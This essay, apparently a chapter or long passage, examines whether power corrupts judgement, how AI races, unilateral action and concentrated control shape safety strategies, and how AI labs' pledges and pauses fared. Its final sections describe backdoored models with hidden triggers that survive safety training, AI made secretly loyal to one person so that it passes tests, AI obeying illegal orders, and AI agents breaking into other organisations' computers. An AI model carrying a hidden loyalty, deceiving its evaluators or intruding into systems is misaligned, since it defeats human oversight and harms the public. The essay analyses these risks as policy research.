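Choosing the right person works only if that person's judgement survives power. Kant thought it could not. Psychologists have tested a milder claim, that power makes people worse at understanding others.

MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”* (2013) describes a 1972 experiment in which David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Some supervisors could raise or cut workers' pay or transfer them, while the others could only persuade. Supervisors with these powers used persuasion alone in 16% of their attempts to influence a worker. They also rated their workers lower and were more likely to attribute the workers' effort to outside motives such as pay. Only 35% of them wanted to meet their worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the supervisors without these powers.

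MacLellan's own version was a pilot with 28 attempts at influence. Supervisors rarely used their powers, and there were no obvious differences in how they rated their workers. The pilot is too small to overturn Kipnis's result, but Kipnis's experiment was also small.

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and three co-authors used a quicker method that many others adopted. They asked some participants to write about a time they had power over somebody, and others about a time somebody had power over them. In one experiment, participants then drew a capital E on their forehead. A third of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the other group.

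In another experiment, 42 students read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended, then emailed the friend that it had been "marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had recalled having power were more inclined to think the friend would see the sarcasm. The effect was large, at 0.77 standard deviations, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.41.

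*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people at 20 universities and online. The effect was 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10, so any real effect of the writing task on this judgement is probably tiny. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the E task in person and adapted it for people online. An online American sample leaned in the predicted direction, but the other samples did not, and the overall effect could not be distinguished from zero.

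Lammers et al., a team that included Galinsky, suggested in 2017 that results depend on how easily people can remember having power. Someone who struggles to think of an example may end the task feeling powerless. If so, the failed replications are weaker evidence about power than they seem, and so are the original experiments.

Reviews of the wider literature also have mixed findings. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how helpful they were. The effect depended partly on whether others could see what they did. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 154 papers and found that feeling powerful explained people's behaviour better than actually having power did. Actual power made people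 bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more cautious.

How people think about their power seems to matter. *Power and Social Information Processing*, a review, concludes that powerful people stereotype others more but judge them no more or less accurately overall. Those who see power as a responsibility read other people better than those who see it as an opportunity. MacLellan describes a 2001 study with a similar finding, in which students divided work between themselves and people who were absent. Students who mainly looked for what they could gain gave more work to the others, while students who felt responsible for others took more themselves.

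None of this evidence supports Kant's view that power inevitably damages judgement, but it gives little reassurance about presidents and chief executives. Remembering an occasion of power for a few minutes is very different from holding office for ten years among people whose careers depend on pleasing you.

### Three explanations for bad judgement in office

When powerful people judge badly, power may have changed them, for example by making them less curious about what others think. Or they may have judged badly before they had power, if the people who compete hardest for it differ from everyone else. Or they may be as capable as ever but have worse information because their staff have stopped bringing them bad news. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, whatever the reason for it, could have made their colleagues less willing to object.

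The table shows how researchers could use very close elections to tell these explanations apart. Luck largely decides who wins such elections, so the winners and losers should be similar beforehand.

| Explanation | What researchers would find | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes people | Narrow winners come to judge worse than narrow losers, even with the same information | Shorter terms |
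| Power-seekers differ from the start | Candidates already differ from other citizens before the election, and winning changes nothing | Other ways of recruiting, such as lotteries |
| Office-holders hear less dissent | Winners judge worse when they rely on their own staff, but as well as losers when both get the same information | Protection for staff who object, and reports from outsiders |

All three could be true at once. Laboratory experiments test only the first, because researchers assign power at random and nobody in the room depends on the participant for a job. The Swedish test scores are relevant to the second. They were recorded before anyone held office and suggest that future politicians were more able than other people, but they don't show whether they were also vainer or less honest.

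*Effect of Holding Office on the Behavior of Politicians* (Enemark et al., 2016) compares Zambian politicians who narrowly won office with those who narrowly lost. In games played for money, the winners were more likely to return a favour, so holding office can change how people behave. It is unclear whether this change is for the worse, since returning favours helps with both honest bargaining and corruption.

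A study of judgement itself could combine this design with Tetlock's scoring. Researchers would ask candidates to forecast events before a close election and again two years later. In the second round, half the questions would come with a full briefing. The other half would come with none, leaving politicians to rely on what their staff told them. If winners did worse only on the questions without a briefing, the problem would be the information they receive. If they did worse on both, power would probably have changed how they think.

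### Appointing people on trial

The worked example at the start assumed a selector who is right two times in three. Selectors can probably do better with forecasters, who can be scored precisely over hundreds of questions. Even two in three may be optimistic for leaders, because nobody can score their aims and their results depend heavily on luck.

With selection this uncertain, it helps to be able to correct mistakes. Suppose an appointment lasts ten years, a good appointee scores 0.8 and a bad one scores 0.2. A board could leave the appointee alone or hold a review after two years. The review removes 80% of bad appointees but also 20% of good ones. The board then picks a replacement as reliably as it did the first time, and the replacement serves the remaining eight years. The table gives the average score over the ten years.

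| Chance that the board picks well | Without a review | With a review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The review adds 0.06 for a board that is right 70% of the time and almost nothing for one that is nearly always right. That gain does not depend on whether power corrupts. If power does corrupt, the case for limiting terms is stronger. When a good appointee's score starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.05 each year, a single ten-year term averages 0.575, while two five-year terms by equally good people average 0.70. But people may also get better at a job with experience, which short terms would waste. The evidence does not show which effect is larger, so repeated reviews, which allow a good appointee to stay, look safer than fixed limits.

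Appointees may behave well during a trial and then change once they feel secure, which is a reason to keep reviewing them. Trials may also lead them to favour quick, visible successes over work with later benefits. Reviews can't undo every mistake, so anyone who gives power to the wise must provide for vetoing their decisions as well as removing them.

The reviewers also need better evidence than the appointee's confidence. An AI company's head of safety could write down, before each release, the probability that outsiders will find a serious fault within three months. With new models appearing every few weeks, the board would soon have enough predictions to score. The board would still learn little about how well its head of safety judges the rarest and worst outcomes, so it would have to keep the veto for those.

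## What competition does to each strategy

A company's board can veto a dangerous release, but it can't stop rivals from releasing similar models. If a less careful company releases one a month later, the veto may only have changed who causes the harm. Competition can undo a good decision whether it came from a wise manager, good advice or a binding rule. Competition also matters to the careful developer's argument, because founding a new company for safety's sake adds another competitor.

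### When safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter.

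Two more quantities describe the race. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other quantity, µ, is the maximum possible capability, on a scale that starts at 0. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

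The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own. Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The rival will hold back only if letting the leader win is worth at least as much, so the safest the leader can be and still win is

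s = Δ / e

A leader whose lead is at least as large as e can afford complete safety.

When enmity is 0.8 and the leader has a large lead of 0.6, its safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With a small lead of 0.1, its safety falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%, even though the leader dislikes disasters just as much. If it kept its safety at 0.75 with the small lead, the rival could win with a safety of just under 0.65.

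The table shows the chance of disaster at three levels of knowledge in races with two and five teams. The figures are calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
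| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, mainly because the best two are likely to be closer together. Hostility between teams also adds to the danger and, surprisingly, so does knowledge of their positions. A team that knows its rival is just ahead can see that a small cut in safety would win the race, whereas a team that has no idea where it stands gains little from such a cut.

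There are exceptions. When both µ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many others.

### One more careful competitor

In this model, adding a third team with the same prospects as the first two cuts the average lead from µ/3 to µ/4. If µ and e are both 1 and everyone's capability is public, the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 75%. The newcomer's good intentions make no difference, because every team already wants to avoid a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which is the opposite of founding a new one.

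A careful newcomer could still help by gaining a large lead or making the other teams less hostile. It could also invent precautions that slow development less, a possibility the model doesn't include.

A careful team could also refuse to cut its safety, whatever its rival does. The paper does not work this out, but its assumptions allow it. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.1 and stays at complete safety. Its only rival can then win with a safety just under 0.9, so the chance of disaster is about 10% instead of 87.5%. Even the leader does better this way. It values a success by the rival at 0.2, so a 90% chance of that success is worth 0.18 to it, compared with 0.125 if it wins the race.

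With the large lead of 0.6, refusing to race would be a mistake, because the rival would win with a safety of about 0.4 and the chance of disaster would be 60% instead of 25%. Refusal also depends on the rival believing it, because a rival that expects the leader to reduce safety will reduce its own further. Refusal works less well against several rivals, who would keep racing each other.

A careful company might do the most good in a close race by promising not to race and keeping its word. It does the most harm if it promises restraint, attracts people and money on that basis, and then competes like everyone else.

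### When everyone means well

Racing teams want to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can do harm even when all its members want only the common good. Suppose that any of N actors could take a harmful step, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

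P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each actor has a 5% chance of wrongly taking the step, the chance that at least one takes it is 5% with one actor, 23% with five and 54% with fifteen. For fifteen actors together to be as safe as that one actor, each could have only a 0.34% chance of error. This is a problem for empowering the wise, because fifteen careful companies could be more dangerous than one company that is several times as error-prone as each of them.

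The curse is roughly the reverse of Condorcet's theorem. The typical judgement decides a vote, but when any actor can go ahead alone, the most optimistic judgement decides. Shared errors make a majority less reliable, but they reduce the danger from the curse. If all fifteen actors erred on the same occasions, the chance of harm would fall back to 5%. Where any actor can block a decision, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can, the most pessimistic actor decides.

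Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can share their evidence, unless the evidence is itself dangerous. They can demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone, and an even larger one if many others could act. Or they can let the group decide, even when they disagree with it. If five actors who are each wrong 5% of the time take a majority vote, the chance of harm drops from 23% to about 0.1%. American biologists did something similar in 1974. They stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until scientists could agree on guidelines at a conference the next year.

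The obvious objection is that many people who acted alone turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done badly in the past, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that encouraging it was useful. *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously anyway. That is true, but a founder who starts a company because they think everyone else is careless probably does not feel especially fallible.

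In one of the paper's examples, the physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned much like the careful developer. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and disclosed what he knew, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

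### How safety research sped up the race

Ngo (2026), a former employee of DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the strongest case against the careful developers. In *What just happened?*, he argues that people who worried about AI safety did much of the work that made modern AI powerful and popular.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed models good enough to discuss human values. Safety researchers also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. John Schulman's team then built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and some of its members hoped that looking things up would make models more honest. A researcher on the team told Ngo that ChatGPT was essentially WebGPT without the web. ChatGPT's launch in 2022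 brought many billions of dollars into AI.

The race then spread to DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved there from OpenAI, where he had seen models more than ten times as large as any the company had released. He urged his new colleagues to catch up, and in 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model. This fits what Armstrong and colleagues found about knowledge, because DeepMind paid little attention to the race until someone arrived who knew how far ahead OpenAI was.

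Researchers often justified this work by pointing to "overhangs". They argued that if AI developed slowly now, cheap computing power and untried ideas would pile up and cause a dangerous leap later, so it was better to use them up early. Ngo replies that people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they wanted to work on, assuming that something else would limit progress, and eventually found reasons to speed up nearly everything.

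Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, thinks the technique mattered less than Ngo claims. He says ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if the company had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a model more than 100 times as large trained without it. But the small model had learned from the raters' preferences, so this comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

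The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, replied to Ngo at length. He agrees that the arguments about overhangs look weak in hindsight, and says he would rethink his career if safety research had made things worse. But he thinks Ngo counts the harms and assumes the benefits were close to zero. He argues that today's models could cause far more havoc but mostly refrain, and that people can monitor much of their reasoning because it is written out in words. He plans to make each generation of AI safe enough to help make the next one safe.

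Ngo thinks many of these things went well by luck. He compares safety researchers in AI companies to people who want to prevent a world war but end up designing more accurate weapons. Each improvement spares some civilians but also attracts money to the arms race.

Ngo does not claim to be sure that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He rejects the journalist Karen Hao's view that only OpenAI could have started the boom in large language models, so on his account some of the acceleration would have happened anyway. He also withdrew his charge that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. But his history weakens the first step of the careful developer's argument, that powerful AI is coming whatever the developer does, because the people who said this had more influence over its arrival than they admitted.

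One comment on Ngo's post suggests why careful groups end up racing. A researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague says that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, and chose not to pursue or publish them. The group received almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Groups that hold back may be too small to influence anyone, so outsiders mostly see the groups that do not hold back.

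### A dropped pledge and a resignation

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

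After the change, how careful Anthropic will be depends on how far ahead it is, roughly as in the equation s = Δ / e. The new policy may be more honest, because Anthropic has several rivals that would probably keep racing each other if it stopped alone. But it also had several rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, so competition was a foreseeable reason for breaking it. Anyone who joined, funded or defended the company because of the pledge relied on a promise that lasted less than two and a half years.

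This was not the first such change. Many people had understood that Anthropic would avoid releasing models more capable than its rivals', though it never made a firm written promise to do so. According to *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, Anthropic had abandoned this restraint by June 2024. Ngo complained that no employee had publicly resigned over Anthropic's decision to push the frontier.

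Soon afterwards, one did resign over the race. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was leaving the industry, saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was behaving responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports his view that many people at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand the risk but believe that someone less careful will win if they stop. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not decide on internally.

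Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not say it was fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but said it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

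According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The people in this dispute mostly agree about the risk but disagree about what one company should do when others will not stop. Sharma and Monalisa observe in the Indian Express that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

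### Did rivals become more careful?

The best argument for the careful developer is that its rivals copied it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies after Anthropic published its own, DeepMind in May 2024. They may have had other reasons, since governments were also asking for such policies. The reply to Ngo calls the rivals' policies weaker than Anthropic's, and describes the framework of Elon Musk's xAI as primitive. DeepMind's policy also says that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available. This is sensible for any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

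The pauses of summer 2026 are better evidence, because they slowed the companies down. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that after their agents broke into other organisations' computers, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would pause some evaluations while they improved their monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training of its latest models.

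So a company can stop, even in a close race. But these pauses came after accidents, and OpenAI had a new flagship on the market by mid-November. The two companies also stopped at around the same time, so each lost less ground to the other. And since OpenAI paused at least as much as Anthropic did, the pauses don't show that Anthropic was more careful.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, while Musk posted that Amodei was right.

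Altman's promise is the clearest case of a careful developer changing a rival's behaviour, and OpenAI did give evaluators access, though less than Anthropic gave METR. But evaluators slow a company down very little. Agreeing to a slower pace would be a much bigger sacrifice, and no company had committed to that when it endorsed the essay.

### Advice in a race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team knows exactly how likely it is to cause a disaster and races anyway, so a further warning would change nothing. Real executives may underestimate the danger, in which case correcting them could help. If Coxon is right, there is more to correct at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where Hubinger can describe the problem as bluntly as any outside adviser.

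Advice might do more good by making rivals less hostile. With a lead of 0.1, cutting the rival's enmity from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.125 to 0.5. Only the rival's enmity matters here, because it determines whether the rival would cut its own safety to overtake. A leader who becomes wiser and less hostile but still means to win can't be any safer than before. An adviser who can meet with only one company should therefore consider choosing the one in second place.

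The effect of advice also depends on its subject. Evidence about whether a model is dangerous helps with the unilateralist's curse, because it makes the most optimistic actor less likely to be wrong, but news of how close competitors are can make a race worse, as it did when Irving arrived at DeepMind. Forecasters and intelligence agencies tend to supply both kinds of information in the same briefing.

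### Rules that bind only some competitors

The race model also shows how much a rule's effect depends on its coverage. Suppose a rule requires a safety level of at least 0.6, the leader is 0.1 ahead, and enmity is 0.8. The paper does not consider such rules, but the table follows from its assumptions.

| Who has to obey the rule | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The leader | 88% |
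| Only the leader, which has one rival | The rival | 50% |
| Only the leader, which has two rivals 0.05 apart | The stronger rival | 94% |
| Everyone | The leader | 30% |

A rule that binds only the leader still does some good when there is one rival, because the rival needs to cut its safety only to just below 0.5 to overtake the leader. With two rivals, the same rule leaves the leader unable to win and puts the rivals in a closer race than before. If the rule binds everyone, the leader can use its small advantage to take extra precautions and reach a safety of 0.7, more than the rule requires.

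A voluntary agreement among AI companies would resemble the table's one-sided rules unless nearly all of them joined. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. In effect, he was saying that each company can judge for itself when to stop, which is the situation in which the unilateralist's curse arises.

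Meta's absence from an agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would matter, because companies outside the leading group have caught up before. According to the reply to Ngo, a Meta model scored one point below Anthropic's best on a widely used index of AI capabilities in July 2024, and an xAI model matched OpenAI's o3 on it a year later. Such an agreement would probably not have held back Meta or xAI.

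A government could bind all the companies in its territory at once. President Trump rejected this in September, as Axios (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. His position is a version of empowering the wise, with himself as the wise ruler. Two weeks later, on the day six companies signed the unenforceable White House accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

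By November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that people could lose control of superintelligence and that the whole industry probably had to leave its "default path". According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. Even an executive who sincerely wants the industry to change course can have no reason to go first.

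Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to impose limits that AI companies have not imposed on themselves. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create an agency to oversee the technology. Opponents of a slowdown say it would let China win. The race model partly supports this objection because a national law would not bind foreign developers, but the danger depends on how many there are and how close behind they are. If American companies are well ahead, they can give up part of their lead for safety and still keep the rest.

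The slowness of political institutions is another obstacle. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Companies could act sooner if each promised to stop provided the others did too. The reply to Ngo suggests that they jointly fund independent tests and agree that, once any model passes a given threshold, none of them will train a much more capable one until certain safety conditions are met. To account for developers outside the agreement, members could also limit how far they go beyond the best outside model.

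A company that makes a conditional promise loses little if its rivals refuse, so the promise is easier to keep than the pledge Anthropic dropped. Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements between American companies more likely. He was less hopeful about other countries, and said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

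## What concentrated control does to each strategy

A race for powerful AI could also end with one company or government so far ahead that its rivals can no longer limit what it does. Much would then depend on the judgement of the few people in control. Kings and dictators are the nearest historical equivalent, and economists have measured how much it matters which one is in charge.

### When leaders die in office

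Growth often changes when a country changes its leader, but the new leader may not be the cause, since a failing economy can also force a leader out. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000, of natural causes or in accidents. They left out assassinations because economic trouble may lead to those too. For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before with its average in the five years after.

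If leaders made no difference, growth would change about as much around these deaths as at any other time. In fact, the variance of the changes was 31% higher. From this excess, Jones and Olken estimate θ, the extra growth that comes from a leader who is one standard deviation better:

θ² = σ² × (J − 1) / T

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth in these countries (6 percentage points), J is the actual variance divided by the usual variance (1.31), and T is the number of years on each side (5). This makes θ about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

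For autocrats alone, J was 1.62 and θ was 2.1 points, enough to raise income per person by more than a fifth over ten years. Jones and Olken detected no effect for democratic leaders. Autocrats had strong effects on growth if they ruled without political parties, but none if their countries had parties. The effects were also much stronger where there was no legislature.

In some countries, economic growth changed sharply after a change of leader. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who had nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year under his successor.

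Democracies differ from autocracies in how they choose and remove leaders as well as in how they constrain them, so the study can't show which difference matters most. Splitting 57 deaths into smaller groups also leaves few cases in each, so the study could have missed a small effect in democracies.

The poorest countries showed no effect either. Jones and Olken suggest that a ruler whose state barely functions may be unable to change much. If they are right, AI systems that carry out orders reliably would make the ruler's quality matter more, even if the constitution stayed the same.

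Jones and Olken's data also provide a weak test of Kant's claim that power corrupts judgement. If rulers got steadily worse in office, growth should improve more after a long-serving ruler dies than after the death of one who had recently taken office. They found no such pattern.

None of this helps anyone to recognise a good autocrat. Yearly growth has a standard deviation of 6 points, so luck alone gives a ten-year average a standard deviation of about 6/√10 ≈ 1.9 points. Of 100 autocrats who made no difference, about 16 would see growth at least 1.9 points above their country's norm, and admirers could credit each of them for it. As Easterly and Pennings point out, citizens can know that leaders matter in general and still know little about their own leader.

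### Inbred kings

*History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), measures rulers' ability directly. It covers 339 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. These monarchs inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and centuries of marriage between relatives had left some less able than others. Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, was the son of an uncle and his niece, and earlier marriages between relatives in his family made him as inbred as a child of siblings.

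Ottinger and Voigtländer used ratings of monarchs' ability that the historian Frederick Adams Woods made in the early 20th century. Woods may have rated some monarchs highly because their states did well. To avoid this bias, they used only the part of each monarch's ability that inbreeding predicted. On this measure, a monarch one standard deviation more able left the state with 16% more territory and 14% more people living in towns.

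They also graded how far parliaments and other institutions limited each ruler. Rulers' ability made almost no difference to borders or to the urban population where they faced "substantial limitations on their authority", but had a strong effect elsewhere.

Woods's prejudices probably did not create the result. He believed that ability ran in families and expected successful dynasties to produce better rulers by intermarrying, so any bias should have worked the other way. Ottinger and Voigtländer also got similar results when they graded the rulers themselves. To check whether trouble had led dynasties to marry closer relatives, they counted only inbreeding from earlier generations, which the parents' own marriage did not cause, and the result held. But parliaments were not assigned at random. States with strong parliaments may have had other strengths, such as rich merchants or good officials,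 that made the king less important.

Territory is also a poor measure of wisdom, since one king's gain was usually another's loss. Able kings fought fewer international wars but won a larger share of their battles. They also tended to improve trade and public order, which may have benefited their subjects, though perhaps not the people they conquered. The study is better evidence that able rulers were powerful than that they were good.

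In both studies, constraints seem to weaken the effect of good rulers as well as bad ones. To illustrate this trade-off, suppose that power is shared equally, that each holder is equally likely to score 0.2 or 0.8 for judgement, and that the quality of decisions is the average of the holders' scores.

| Holders of power | Expected quality | Chance of 0.3 or worse | Chance of 0.7 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
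| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |

Concentration leaves the expected quality unchanged but makes very good and very bad results much more likely. Someone who could reliably pick the right ruler would want only one. Nobody has shown that they can, and when mistakes are irreversible the bad results matter more than the good ones. (The example leaves out the unilateralist's curse, which gets worse as the number of holders grows.)

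### Why rulers have needed other people

Parliaments could constrain kings because kings needed something from them. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, but had to recall it in 1640 to pay for a war with the Scots. Dean Ball argues more generally in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who obey, officials who run the government, and people who work and pay taxes. He quotes Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies can adapt to AI, but the essay gives only his own views.

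All these groups can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank withheld money and workers went on a general strike. The coup collapsed within a week. But the regular army had also refused to fire on the rebels, so refusal does not always protect a constitution.

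Needing many helpers also makes a plot hard to keep secret. If a plot requires N people, and each has an independent probability p of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If each member of a plot has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a plot with 100 members has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, one with ten members has a 60% chance, and one with three has an 86% chance. The unilateralist's curse works in the public's favour here, because one member acting alone can stop a crime that all the others support.

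A ruler's need for other people's cooperation is far from a complete check on his power. Stalin found enough people to run his police and his camps, since fear and privilege can get many people to cooperate. But even he needed officials and soldiers, and he could not copy the loyal ones.

### How AI could remove that need

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how one person or a small group could seize power with AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this, and that such a coup could happen in an established democracy.

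One danger is that leaders replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. A president could insist that military drones follow the president's orders even when they are illegal. The drones would fire on a crowd even if human soldiers might refuse. After a coup, strikes would achieve little if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could also replace the supporters who helped carry out the coup, so anyone thinking of joining one has reason to worry.

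The head of an AI company might also order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Governments and armies would then buy systems that passed every test but served him. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, researchers at Anthropic have trained models that behave normally until a hidden trigger makes them hostile, and standard safety training did not always remove the trigger. A planted trigger is much simpler than a plan to seize a country, but the experiment suggests that passing ordinary tests is weak evidence of loyalty.

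The remaining danger is that senior people in a company or government might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outwit everyone else. They might not ask the AI to do anything that looks like a coup until late in the process.

All three dangers require AI systems that do what their controllers want, which present systems don't always do. A leader who had replaced the army with agents like those that broke into Hugging Face might be the first to lose control of them. This unreliability offers protection that would disappear if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue their controllers' aims. Safety research that prevents AI from seizing power could therefore make it easier for people to seize power, unless someone also settles whose orders the systems should follow and which orders they should refuse.

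Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against such misuse, search their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical jobs from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's secretly loyal AI could control them all. 80,000 Hours adds that military AI should need authorisation from several people before it takes extreme action.

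### Elections that decide very little

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections, though they no longer decide much. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards people who approve of the technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer voters the most generous handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public believes.

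Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies and states even if no person or AI system tried to seize power. They argue that these institutions have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. Once AI does the work better, they expect leaders who keep humans involved to lose out to leaders who don't. Each change also makes the next one harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

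Hadshar compares a government that lives on revenue from AI to an oil-rich autocracy that hardly needs its citizens' taxes. Norway, however, was already a well-governed democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive the loss of their original economic basis, at least if they are strong beforehand. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and a country run by AI might not.

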